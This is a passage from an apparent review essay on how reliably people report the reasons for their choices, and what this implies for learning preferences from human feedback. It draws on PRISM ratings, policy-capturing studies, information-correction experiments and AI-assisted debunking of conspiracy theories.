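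There is separate evidence that the labels can be unstable. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some annotation responses aren't preferences. They borrow the idea of a non-attitude from research on opinion polls, where people without an opinion often give an answer anyway, to be helpful or to avoid looking ignorant. They distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind, and which may therefore change the next time they're asked.

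Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, where the same annotator had scored an identical exchange at least 15 points apart out of 100. One annotator scored a simple reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. Four more looked like slips, and one like a real view that hadn't settled.

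These proportions describe only ratings that were already inconsistent. Among all 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges rated by the same annotator, the two scores were within 15 points of each other in 80%. The researchers also sorted the cases largely by content, counting a response as a non-attitude if the exchange gave no plausible basis for a preference, which helps explain why every inconsistent rating of a greeting was counted as one. They accept that many judgments reflect stable preferences, especially where one answer is clearly better.

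Non-attitudes are a different problem from confabulation. If asked why she gave the reply to "Hello" a 50, the annotator would no doubt give a reason, such as that it was a bit impersonal. But she may not have had a preference in the first place, in which case a learner could correct any factual mistake in her reason and still have no preference to recover.

### The missing premise

People fluently defend choices they didn't make. To conclude from this that the reasons they give for their real choices are false, we must also assume that they explain real choices in the same way as swapped ones, without drawing on whatever led them to choose.

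The main support for this premise is that both kinds of explanation look alike. In Wu's study, justifications of undetected swaps were as long as justifications of real choices and took as long to write. But different processes could produce similar explanations. People may remember something of why they chose and use it when it fits the option in front of them. After a swap, the memory no longer fits, so they describe the good points of what they see. They would then confabulate after a swap and otherwise tell the truth. Or people may never remember, and always describe the good points of what they see. Either way, the swaps would produce the same confident and mistaken explanations.

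Testing people only on swapped choices shows how often they give a reason when it isn't true of them. A learner also needs to know how often they give it when it is true, because a stated reason is evidence only if the second rate is higher than the first.

Some findings fit better with people remembering something about their real choice. Over a third of the justifications that Wu's annotators wrote for swapped answers described the answer they had really chosen, and the Argentine participants had less confidence in opinions that weren't theirs. These results suggest that the real choice and the reasons for it can still influence what people say, even when an experiment is designed to mislead them.

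Even if the premise were true, the reasons people give could still be true. By Nisbett and Wilson's account, people would then know no more about their own choices than a well-informed stranger, but a stranger's guess is often correct. In one of Nisbett and Wilson's own studies, most people who watched an out-of-focus film correctly said that the blur hadn't affected their ratings. Other researchers have measured what drives people's real choices and sometimes found that it agrees well with what people report.

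Person B, who says "because it deters murder" but cares only about desert, is also unlikely to have made the shoppers' mistake. Hardly anyone would think of the order of items on a table as a reason for choosing one, but almost everyone has heard the view that murderers deserve to die, and plenty of people are willing to say it. If people explain themselves by picking the most plausible cause, B should easily pick desert. Carlsmith's sentencing studies are better evidence that people like B exist.

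## How accurately people report what drives their choices

Researchers can use a swapped photograph to prove that a stated reason is false, but not that one is true, because they don't know what produced the original choice. Other researchers have each person make a long series of choices, estimate from those choices how much each feature of the options mattered, and then ask the person how much each one mattered.

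### Recovering the weights

Psychologists call this method policy capturing or judgment analysis. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) describe it as a way of bringing out the consistent policy beneath a person's inconsistent judgments. Suppose a renter chooses between pairs of homes that differ in size, kitchen quality and how quiet the street is. The researcher assumes that she values each home by a weighted sum,

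R(home) = w₁·size + w₂·kitchen + w₃·quiet

and puts this reward into the logistic choice rule that preference learners use. A program then searches for the weights that would make her actual choices most probable. If she keeps accepting a poor kitchen to get a larger home, w₁ comes out larger than w₂. Afterwards she rates how much she cared about each attribute, and the researcher correlates her ratings with the fitted weights.

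A correlation of 1 means the two sets of weights rise and fall together exactly, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they are opposite. The table shows three imaginary renters with the same fitted weights.

| | Size | Kitchen | Quiet street | Correlation with the fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted weights of all three renters | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | |
| Reports of a renter who evens out the differences | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 |
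| Reports of a renter who underrates the street | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.87 |
| Reports of a renter who mixes up size and kitchen | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −1 |

The first of these renters gets a perfect score even though she understates how much more she cares about size than kitchens. The correlation mainly measures whether people know the pattern of their weights, rather than exactly how large each weight is.

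The method works best when the researcher controls the options. If every large home in the set also had a good kitchen, the renter's choices would fit a love of space and a love of cooking equally well. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* warns that when attributes are correlated like this, different indices of importance often disagree.

Researchers have disagreed for decades about how accurately people report what drives their choices. John and Edwards (1978), in *Subjective versus statistical importance weights*, took their results as strong evidence that people are aware of their own thinking. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, review the field, including Reilly and Doherty (1992), *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*. They conclude more cautiously that people have real but partial insight into how much weight they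 give each factor, and that this insight depends on how researchers measure it.

### Renting a home and picking a film

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies with 1,144 people in the United States. In three of them, each participant chose 100 times between two homes to rent or two real films. A table listed nine attributes of each option, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic for homes, or plot and dialogue for films. Participants had to wait seven seconds before each choice so that they would read the table, and those choosing films had to watch the trailer of a film they had picked. The researchers told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but did not say they would have to report on it.

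Earlier studies assumed that everyone weighs all the attributes, as in the formula above. Morris and colleagues also allowed for three shortcuts: deciding on a single attribute, giving equal weight to every attribute that matters, and noting only which option is better on an attribute, not by how much. Only 40% of participants used the full formula.

The table gives the average correlation between reported and fitted weights.

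| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, different pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| All choosers | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Choosers who used more than one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Observers guessing a chooser's weights | about 0.63 | not tested | about 0.32 |

About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute and could score 1 just by naming it. Leaving them out lowers the averages only a little, so they don't account for the result. Accuracy also stayed about the same when the researchers dropped the attributes that people said they hadn't cared about, so it doesn't come only from people knowing which attributes they had ignored.

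People can accurately report what drives their choices without introspection. A renter might remember that she kept picking the larger home and infer that she likes space, or she might say what anyone would guess about renters. On Nisbett and Wilson's account, a stranger with the same information should do as well as she does. Morris and colleagues tested this by pairing 421 observers with earlier participants. Each observer saw all of one person's choices, estimated how much weight that person gave each feature, and earned more for a better answer. The choosers were more accurate, even without that incentive. For homes, their reports explained twice as much of the variation in the weights fitted to their choices as the observers' reports did, and for films, five times as much.

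A chooser could still know things about herself that an observer doesn't, such as how miserable she was in her last small flat. If that explained her accuracy, people with more experience of renting should have reported their weights more accurately, but they didn't. Observers who were demographically similar to the chooser also did no better than other observers. Morris and colleagues think introspection is the most likely explanation but don't claim to have ruled out the others.

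The researchers also described the home-rental task to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the results. Their average prediction for the correlation was 0.44. Three predicted 0.80 and nobody predicted more. Senior faculty were furthest off, at 0.32. The scientists did better on a harder question, which asked how many participants would correctly report every shortcut they had or hadn't used. They predicted 36%, and the actual figures were 35% and 36%. Guessing would get one in six right.

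Some participants reported their weights almost perfectly, and others did worse than chance. Accuracy varied with how people had chosen, how well the fitted model matched their choices and whether they had understood the questions, but together these explained at most about a quarter of the variation. None of the personal characteristics Morris and colleagues measured, including scores on questionnaires about how well people think they understand themselves, predicted accuracy. A preference learner therefore can't identify the reliable reporters by asking people whether they have insight into their choices.

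### Rating chatbot answers

Chen and colleagues got a less favorable result from PRISM, the dataset in which Ghafouri's team found inconsistent ratings. Its 1,396 participants first rated how important it was to them that a language model be factual, creative, safe, helpful and so on, then held about six conversations each. Up to four models answered the opening message of each conversation, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100, which gave 29,347 scored answers from 21 models.

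The strongest influence Chen and colleagues found on the scores was answer length, which the opening survey did not mention. An answer one standard deviation longer than others in the same conversation scored 5.6 points higher, after adjusting for its other features and the model that wrote it. Lists and headings raised scores by 1.9 points, and refusals or phrases such as "as an AI" lowered them by 2.1.

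Chen and colleagues tested whether people rewarded the qualities they had said they wanted. They first measured each quality in an answer with simple counts. For "factual and informative", for example, a program counted the numbers and capitalised words per 100 words. People who gave a quality higher priority hardly rewarded answers with higher counts any more than others did. A rise of one standard deviation in priority added 0.09 points to the reward, which could easily be chance.

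The researchers then measured each quality by how other participants had perceived the model that wrote the answer. By this measure, the same rise in priority added 0.93 points, so people who put factual answers near the top of their list did favour models that others found factual. Pairing each priority with a different quality made the effect disappear, which suggests that people weren't just favouring models that were good at everything. However, the 21 models' reputations for different qualities were very closely correlated, which makes the qualities hard to separate.

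Counts of numbers and names failed partly because they didn't match what participants noticed. These counts barely predicted whether participants found an answer factual, though they did find longer answers more factual.

Participants could also comment on each conversation in their own words, and some asked for shorter or longer answers. Those who asked for shorter answers more often in their other conversations rewarded length less. The reward for length averaged 5.6 points, and it was 0.8 points lower for each standard deviation increase in such requests. This held when Chen and colleagues used only comments from earlier conversations. Oddly, comments on the same conversation showed no clear link. The program that searched for the requests missed about four in five of them. The relative priorities participants gave in the opening survey didn't predict the reward for length.

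After each conversation, participants rated how much each quality had mattered in choosing their favourite answer. These ratings correlated with how good they thought the answer was on that quality, but had almost no relation to the answer's measured features. When someone says she chose an answer because it was informative, a learner can infer that she found it informative, but not why.

Information about the person did little to improve prediction. A model that ignored individual differences ranked 65.8% of answer pairs correctly. Adding personal information raised this by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model with no personal information raised it by 1.11 points. The stated priorities brought no detectable improvement. This is a working paper, and Chen and colleagues added many of the analyses after writing their plan, but they say which ones.

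### Showing an agent or telling it

People may know what they want but write it down badly. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 American adults choose between the lotteries in each of 13 pairs, then describe their preferences in writing for an AI agent that would choose for them. Participants could look back at their choices while writing, and their bonus might depend on what the agent picked. They then made 13 more choices, and Ellis and Huang counted how many of these each of several agents predicted.

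| What the agent received about the person | Choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| The person's written description | 71% |
| The person's 13 earlier choices | 74% |
| A description that an AI wrote from those choices | 73% |

The descriptions therefore gave about two-thirds as much improvement as the choices did. Two well-chosen earlier choices were enough to match a description. An AI could write descriptions that worked nearly as well as the choices, so Ellis and Huang conclude that the main difficulty was putting preferences into words. The human descriptions averaged 239 characters and the AI ones 1,546, so many people may not have written enough.

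Descriptions did worst for people whose choices don't follow expected utility theory. Suppose someone prefers a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but also prefers a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair is the first with every chance cut to a quarter, so under the theory the person shouldn't switch, although many people do. An agent told to "play it safe" would get the second choice wrong. Each pattern of this kind lowered accuracy by 4.1 points for the agent given the description and by 2.6 points for the agent given the choices.

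Participants also chose which of the two agents would act for them. Among those for whom one agent did better, 56% picked that agent, which is not reliably better than chance. When agents had both sources and the sources disagreed, those built on Claude Opus 4.5 followed the description 67% of the time, and those built on GPT-5.4 followed it 49% of the time.

In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) combined observing people's choices with asking people to describe themselves. They fitted a model to people's choices, translated its weights into plain descriptions, and let people correct them. The corrections improved predictions of further choices, both in moral dilemmas (450 people) and in choosing films (449 people). People could therefore add information that their earlier choices hadn't supplied, at least when they had a draft to correct.

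### Deciding who gets a kidney

Another difficulty is that people don't always make the same moral choice twice. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), participants chose which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. A table described the patients by eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of children, drinking and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 such choices, and six of them came up twice in every session. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answers to these repeated cases between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the cases were difficult.

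People who finished all five sessions also scored how much each feature had influenced their decisions, ranked the features, and could describe their strategy in words. Keswani and colleagues compared these reports with each feature's importance in models fitted to the same people's choices. They made the comparison in four groups that differed in how steady people's answers and fitted models were.

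Surprisingly, for the scores, the gap was larger for people whose answers were steady than for the others (p = 0.05). Keswani and colleagues think that these people based their decisions on very few features but still reported several others as relevant. The gap didn't differ reliably between groups for the rankings (p = 0.65) or the written descriptions (p = 0.25). These tests compare the groups, so they don't show how accurate people were overall, and only 132 people finished all five sessions.

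A steady participant who listed extra features may not have been mistaken. If she mostly goes by the years of life gained, and considers the number of children only when two patients would gain about the same number of years, children will affect few of her 60 choices. Her fitted model will then give them little importance, even though she cares about them.

### Why the results differ

The studies gave people quite different things to report on.

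| | What people saw when choosing | What they reported | Choices or ratings per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Nine named attributes in a table | A score for each attribute | 100 |
| Keswani and colleagues | Eight named features in a table | Scores, a ranking and a description | 60 per session |
| Ellis and Huang | Prizes, odds and five summary figures | A description in their own words | 13 |
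| Chen and colleagues | Whole written answers | The importance of general qualities, then comments | About 21 |

Morris's renters reported on attributes they had just seen by name 100 times. Chen's raters read ordinary prose with no label giving each answer's length. Morris and colleagues accept that people may be less aware of influences that aren't stated explicitly, and they suggest testing whether people can report the effect of subtle visual cues. The position of the stockings in Nisbett and Wilson's study was an influence of this kind. People could report accurately on listed attributes and still miss the effect of something unlisted.

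The wording of people's reports may also matter. "Factual and informative" describes a quality that a reader infers from an answer, while "shorter" describes length, which a program can count. Stated priorities agreed with behaviour when Chen and colleagues measured perceived qualities, and requests about length agreed with the reward for length. Chen and colleagues find this explanation plausible but haven't tested it directly. The two kinds of report also differed in timing, since people stated their priorities before any conversation and commented afterwards.

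People can more easily report how they choose when they rely on a single attribute, as a renter does who always takes the larger home. Reports were less accurate for films than for homes, and only 15% of people choosing films used a single attribute, compared with about half of those choosing homes. This can't fully explain the difference, because reports were still less accurate for films after the researchers excluded people who used a single attribute.

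A low correlation may also come from errors in the fitted weights. Morris and colleagues found in simulations that they needed many choices to estimate one person's weights. Chen and colleagues had only about 21 ratings per participant, and the weights they fitted to half of a participant's conversations had a correlation of only 0.02 with those from the other half. Agreement was almost as poor for simulated raters with real and stable differences. So when a PRISM participant's stated priorities don't match her fitted weights, the mismatch doesn't show whether her self-report or the fitted weights are wrong.

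### Attributes and factual beliefs

These studies all test what people report about attributes, and none tests a claim that a factual belief caused a judgment, such as "I support the death penalty because it deters murder". When a table lists a home as being on a busy street, the renter accepts that, and the only open question is how much she minds. In the formula S = d·L + r, this is like telling everyone d and asking them to report L.

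Person B's statement implies that his L is large when it is really zero. Keswani's steady participants may have made a similar mistake when they listed features that had hardly affected their choices. But they had made hundreds of choices in which the features varied, whereas B has only ever judged the death penalty with one belief about deterrence, so he has never had a chance to notice that his support would stay the same if the belief changed. He may also cite deterrence because it feels like the more respectable reason, a pressure people don't face when explaining why they want a big kitchen. Morris and colleagues warn that people may be less accurate, or less willing to be honest, about social choices.

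A researcher could describe to B 100 imaginary countries with different deterrence figures and see whether the figures affected where he would keep the death penalty. But like the ten-year histories described earlier, this would show only how he responds to facts he has agreed to imagine. To test what his real support depends on, the researcher would have to change what he believes about deterrence.

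PRISM comes closest to showing that a factual belief affects people's choices. A participant who says she chose an answer because it was informative is making a claim about it that may be false, since longer answers seemed more factual to readers whether or not they were. A learner trained only on her scores would infer that she likes long answers. But if she reported her reason accurately and misjudged which answer contained more information, the learner should give her informative answers even when they are short. However, she rated the answer's qualities and her reasons together after choosing, so she may have called the answer informative because she already preferred it.

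## What happens to a judgment when its factual basis is corrected

Someone who supports the death penalty only because they think it saves lives should support it less after learning that it doesn't deter murder, while someone who supports it only because they think murderers deserve it should support it as much as before. Researchers can look for this difference by giving people real information and then asking for their judgment. Unlike a hypothetical question, this doesn't require people to predict how they would react to a fact they don't believe.

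### The knowledge-deficit model

Scientists and officials often give the public information in the hope of winning agreement. This hope rests on the knowledge-deficit model, the view that the public disagrees with experts because it lacks information and will agree once it has it. Under this model, all disagreement in the formula S = d·L + r comes from d, the factual belief, and experts and the public give the same weights to lives and desert.

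Wynne's *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992) connects the view that public dissent comes from misunderstanding with a 1985 Royal Society report on the public understanding of science. He thinks the report revealed a broad anxiety among scientists and policy makers that the public couldn't or wouldn't understand "correct" messages about risk. In his view the anxiety feeds itself, because people treated as ignorant become more alienated, and experts take their alienation as further proof of the problem. Wynne (2008) describes his target as "public deficit model" explanations of public dissent.

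### Sheep farmers and caesium

Wynne's own evidence came from long interviews with hill farmers in Cumbria, in northern England. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident, thunderstorms in May 1986 dropped radioactive caesium on parts of upland Britain. Scientists and political leaders dismissed the effects as negligible. Six weeks later the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas, with assurances that it would last about three weeks. After three weeks, the government extended the ban indefinitely. About 150 Cumbrian farms were still under restrictions when Wynne wrote.

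The scientists had based their forecasts on alkaline clay soils, which bind caesium so that plants can't absorb it. Cumbrian hills have acid, peaty soil, where caesium stays mobile, so the grass kept absorbing it and the lambs kept eating the grass. Farmers who followed official advice to wait before selling missed the deadline for compensation.

The scientists also ignored what the farmers knew. They spread a mineral called bentonite on fenced plots to see whether it would bind the caesium, and grazed sheep there. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming open hills would lose condition behind fences, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists later quietly abandoned the experiment for that reason.

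The farmers also had an older reason for distrust. They lived near the Sellafield nuclear complex, where a reactor fire in 1957 had sent caesium and iodine over much the same land. The authorities kept a good deal about the fire secret, and the fuller story emerged only after 1987. The farmers weren't sure whom to believe about the source of the caesium in their sheep.

Distrust of this kind limits how much information changes the beliefs of even someone who reasons correctly. Suppose a farmer thinks there is a 50% chance that his land is safe, and officials announce that it is. If he thinks they would say so 90% of the time when land is safe and 20% of the time when it isn't, he should raise his estimate to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or 82%. If he thinks they would say so 80% of the time even when land is unsafe, he should raise it only to 53%. In the second case he understands the announcement but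 has good reason to give it little weight.

Wynne goes further, arguing that people's beliefs and trust come from their social relationships and identities. He rejects models that treat beliefs and values as fixed things inside a person. Belief–value decomposition is such a model, and if he is right, the d that a learner measures may depend on who is asking. *Woolly thinking in the field*, a sceptical review in Times Higher Education, questions whether talk of social identity adds much to the plain story of confused officials who ignored good advice. Even the plain story shows that the farmers' resistance didn't come from missing information alone. But the experts in this case were badly wrong, and people also resist experts who are right.

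### Changing a belief at random

In an information-provision experiment, researchers ask people what they believe about some fact, give accurate information to a randomly chosen group, check whether that group's belief has changed, and compare its judgments with those of a control group. *Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2021) surveys the method and recommends how to carry out each step.

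Random choice avoids the problem in the imaginary survey of 10,000 people, where belief in deterrence and belief in desert went together. When a coin toss decides who gets the information, the informed and uninformed groups have the same values on average. If the information changes only the belief in deterrence, the researcher can apply to the two groups the same division that gave one person's L from two levels of belief:

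L = (S informed − S control) / (d informed − d control)

A correction rarely persuades people completely. The table shows what would happen to the four supporters from earlier sections if a correction lowered their belief in deterrence from 2 to either 1.5 or 0.

| | Chance of supporting before | After d falls to 1.5 | After d falls to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A (lives only) | 88% | 82% | 50% |
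| Person B (desert only) | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Person C (both, each too weak alone to match A or B) | 88% | 85% | 73% |
| Person D (both, at full strength) | 98% | 97% | 88% |

Suppose everyone in a survey were like Person A, and the correction lowered d to 1.5. Support would be 6 points lower in the informed group, and the researcher would need about 500 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. If half were like A and half like B, the gap would be 3 points and each group would need about 1,800 people. So when a survey of a few hundred people finds no effect from a mild correction, half of them may still have meant what they said about deterrence.

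The opposite mistake is also possible. Haaland and colleagues warn about experimenter demand, where respondents guess what the researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly. A person who reads about deterrence and then reports less support out of politeness would look like Person A.

### Beliefs that moved without the policy views

Kuziemko, Norton and colleagues (2015), in *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?*, gave a large amount of information to half of just over 4,000 American online workers. Interactive pages showed them where they stood in the income distribution and what they would have earned if growth since 1980 had been evenly shared. Other pages covered the past relationship between top tax rates and economic growth, and how few estates pay the estate tax. The information raised the share who called inequality a "very serious problem" by over 35%, about a third of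 the gap between liberals and conservatives. But support for policies such as higher top tax rates, a higher minimum wage and food stamps rose only slightly, often by too little to distinguish from chance.

People who cite inequality as their reason for wanting redistribution may still mean it. Kuziemko and colleagues ran further experiments with about 6,000 new respondents, which suggest other explanations for the earlier results. The original information had lowered trust in government, perhaps because people blamed politicians for letting inequality grow. The researchers then lowered trust directly, by asking a new group about things like lobbyists and the Wall Street bailout. This didn't significantly change views about how much inequality or poverty there was, but it reduced support for all the anti-poverty policies except the minimum wage, which needs no direct transfers from the government.

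The original information may therefore have pushed policy views in two directions. Suppose support for redistribution equals concern about inequality multiplied by trust in government. If concern rises by 35% and trust falls by 26%, support barely changes, even though both affect it. The division above would then give inequality a weight of about zero, because it assumes that the information changed only one thing.

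Some respondents also seem not to have connected the problem with the policies. Material designed to evoke empathy for families at the poverty line raised concern but barely affected policy views. A version that reused much of this material and added what the minimum wage and food stamps provide to such a family raised support for the minimum wage and most of the anti-poverty programs. Kuziemko and colleagues don't regard these explanations as definitive.

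The estate tax was an exception, and many people behaved like Person A on this subject. Learning how few estates pay the tax more than doubled support for raising it, and the effect was almost the same a month later. More people also said they would send a petition to one of their senators. Kuziemko and colleagues think the effect occurred because respondents had been wildly wrong about the share of estates that pay. That fact bears directly on who would lose money, so anyone who had opposed the tax because they expected it to hit ordinary families no longer had that reason.

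Corrections about immigration have usually had less effect. Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2019), in *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration*, tested the theory that people dislike a minority more the larger they think it is. Non-Hispanic Americans overestimate how many people in the country are foreign-born, but in seven survey experiments over 11 years, correcting them did little to change their attitudes. According to an account of the findings reprinted in Hot Air's *Americans vastly overestimate the number of immigrants* (2018), estimates in one experiment fell by 6 percentage points among people who saw the right figure and by 11 among those whose own estimate the researchers explicitly corrected. Neither their views of what immigration does to the country nor the level of immigration they wanted changed consistently.

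Nyhan, Porter and colleagues, in *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, tested fact-checks of a candidate's misleading claims, in one case straight after a debate. The fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate but hardly changed how they felt about the candidate.

These last two findings are weak evidence about stated reasons, because the researchers gave everyone the same correction, whether or not they had given the mistaken claim as a reason. Few people support a candidate because his figures are all correct. If one respondent in 20 opposed immigration because of the numbers and changed their mind after the correction, the average attitude would hardly change.

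### Attitudes that followed the facts

Some corrections do change attitudes. McPhetres, Rutjens and colleagues (2019), in *Modifying attitudes about modified foods*, taught people the science behind genetically modified (GM) food. According to a University of Rochester news release, the lessons were part of a five-week study of 231 undergraduates, who became more positive about GM food, more willing to eat it and less likely to think it risky. In the group that learned the science, 68% said they would definitely eat GM food. The release presents these results as direct support for the deficit model.

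The five-week study supports the idea that some of the students' attitudes rested on ignorance. But the lessons may also have made students more familiar with the technology or more trusting of its developers, so a learner couldn't use the result to decide which stated reason shaped their attitudes. Undergraduates who take part in such a study may also be more willing to learn from scientists than Wynne's farmers were.

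Evidence can reduce belief even in conspiracy theories. Many psychologists hold that people believe these theories to satisfy psychological needs, which would make the beliefs hard to change with evidence. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected that earlier corrections had failed because they were too generic. They had believers discuss a theory they believed with GPT-4 Turbo, a language model that answered with evidence against that theory, while a control group talked to the model about something unrelated. Belief in the discussed theory fell by about 20% and was still down two months later. Belief in other conspiracy theories also fell.

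In 2026 *Science* attached an expression of concern to the article. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explains that the team had applied its screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. The team reported that its corrected results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and size, and *Science* began evaluating them. Costello and colleagues then released corrected data in September 2026, with 2,044 believers in the main analyses and the same 20% reduction. Brendan Nyhan, one of the researchers on the fact-checking study, reports in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

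In Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*, Robbie Sutton, a psychologist at the University of Kent, points out that a 20% fall in belief would take someone from 80 to about 64 on a 100-point scale. He notes that most participants still believed their theory afterwards, and that the longings that drew them to it remain. But a belief can satisfy a need and still respond to evidence, so a preference learner shouldn't treat a motivated belief as a fixed part of a person's values.

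Later studies looked for the cause of the effect. *Just the facts*, an experiment in which 1,297 people each had one of eight versions of the dialogue, found that the effect persisted in most versions and came mainly from the factual content. Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, describes another experiment, in which the effect did not depend on whether people thought they were talking to a machine or a person.

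A 2026 follow-up tested the method on theories that were only days old. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* reports that researchers recruited 1,514 American adults with conspiratorial beliefs about the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 or the killing of Charlie Kirk in September 2025. A conversation of about seven minutes lowered belief by around 7 points on a 100-point scale compared with a chat about cats and dogs. It was five to seven times as effective as a fact sheet with 15 referenced items, which implies that the fact sheet lowered belief by only 1 to 1.5 points. Many information experiments use something closer to the fact sheet than the conversation.

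Most of this work measures whether a belief changed, not whether judgments based on it changed too. In *AI dialogues reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories and antisemitism*, Rand reports an experiment that measured both. The experiment randomly assigned 1,224 Americans who endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory to a debunking conversation with a language model or to one of two control conditions. The debunking reduced the belief, and participants who had initially viewed Jews unfavorably came to view them more favorably. Some of their hostility therefore seems to have depended on the false claim, though the conversation may also have softened them in other ways, such as by bringing up the harm these theories have done.

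### Tailored arguments and the backfire effect

Many researchers once feared that correcting a false claim would backfire by making people more confident in it. Nyhan and Jason Reifler found this effect in two of five studies in 2010, but Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter found no cases when they tested for it in 2018. All four later worked together on the fact-checking study. Most researchers now think that backfire is rare and that corrections make both Democrats and Republicans more accurate, though the improvement fades with time.

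Researchers disagree about how well corrections work on average. In a meta-analysis of 75 studies of scientific misinformation, Chan and Albarracín estimated the effect of corrections at 0.11 standard deviations, with an uncertainty range from −0.04 to 0.26, and concluded that such corrections were, on average, unsuccessful. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) argue in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* that this result is mistaken, and Chan and Albarracín (2025) have replied. Neither side claims that corrections backfire, and even the low end of the range would be a backfire of only 0.04 standard deviations.

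One gap in the evidence is that people may become more entrenched only on issues they care about. *The Fairest Test*, an essay on research by Yamil Velez and Patrick Liu, points out that when everyone in an experiment reads the same text, some care deeply about its subject and others don't care at all. Velez and Liu (2025), in *Confronting Core Issues*, therefore asked people what mattered to them and had GPT-3 write a counterargument for each person. According to Wippell's summary for the American Political Science Association, opposing views did not always reduce or always increase division, and how people argued mattered as well as the topic.

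Someone whose view hardens after a hostile argument may be reacting to the hostility. A learner that took the hardening as proof that the person's stated reason didn't matter to their view could mistake a reaction to rudeness for a fact about their values. A softened view is ambiguous too, because arguments usually mix facts with appeals to values. If someone reads that executions don't deter crime and that the state has no business killing people, and then turns against the death penalty, either claim could have persuaded them.

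### Why a judgment may stay the same

Suppose a woman says she supports the death penalty because it deters murder, then reads good evidence that it doesn't and supports it as firmly as before. Her stated reason may have been a rationalization, but there are other explanations.

| Why her judgment may not have changed | What would rule it out |
|---|---|
| The correction barely affected her belief | Measuring the belief again and finding a large change |
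| She understood the correction but distrusts its source | Repeating it from a source she named as trustworthy beforehand, and checking that she now believes it |
| She has another reason that is enough on its own | Finding no drop even on a finely graded scale of support |
| She doesn't see how the fact bears on the policy | Spelling out the connection and finding no change |
| The information also changed something that pulls the other way | Measuring other likely influences, such as trust in the courts, in both groups |
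| Her judgment needs time to catch up | Measuring belief and judgment again some weeks later |
| She replaced the lost reason with a new one | Recording all her reasons beforehand and comparing any change with the control group's |

A graded scale helps with the third explanation because it can detect a loss of support that a yes-or-no question would miss, such as Person D's. The scale needs to distinguish degrees of strong support, since D could otherwise choose "strongly support" both before and after the correction.

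Waiting creates its own problem because corrections fade. If the woman's support is unchanged after a month, she may have gone back to believing in deterrence, so the researcher has to measure both her belief and her support again. The delay wasn't a problem in the estate tax experiment, since the new view lasted the month. In a slow change of mind, the belief would change at once and the judgment weeks later, so an experiment that ends after 15 minutes can't detect it.

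Replacing one reason with another is the hardest response to identify. In *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?*, Rovelo, Hyde and Landgrave (2026) gave Americans accurate information about how much welfare Mexican immigrants use. Attitudes to immigration changed little, which the study's subtitle attributes to "Motivated Reasoning and Shifting Goalposts". For example, an opponent of immigration who had cited welfare might cite jobs instead.

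The control group is needed because people's stated reasons change even when nobody corrects them. Suppose supporters of the death penalty rate the importance of desert before and after the experiment, and the average rises from 2 to 4 among those who learned that executions don't deter but stays at 2 in the control group. The correction must have caused the rise, but the informed group could have either invented the new reason or held it all along. A researcher could check whether desert affects any of their other judgments, for example by giving them Carlsmith's sentencing tasks.

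## Mistaking a value for an error

Researchers can often tell whether a judgment depended on a belief by correcting the belief and measuring the judgment again. A preference learner can rarely do this, because the annotator may no longer be available. It has the judgment, a stated factual reason and perhaps good evidence that the reason is false. It can still act on the corrected preference, which is its prediction of what the person would want with true beliefs. There is a good argument for doing so, but the argument fails when the learner mistakes something the person values for a factual error.

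### The argument for correcting

1. People want to get what they would want if they were well informed, even when they now ask for something else.
2. This person's preference rests on a false belief.
3. So the learner should give them what they would want without that belief.

Easy cases make this mistake tempting. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) describes a shopper, Ben, who picks a can of anchovies off a shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains it. If a learner already knows that Ben hates anchovies, it has evidence that he made a mistake, and hardly anyone would object if it handed him the tuna.

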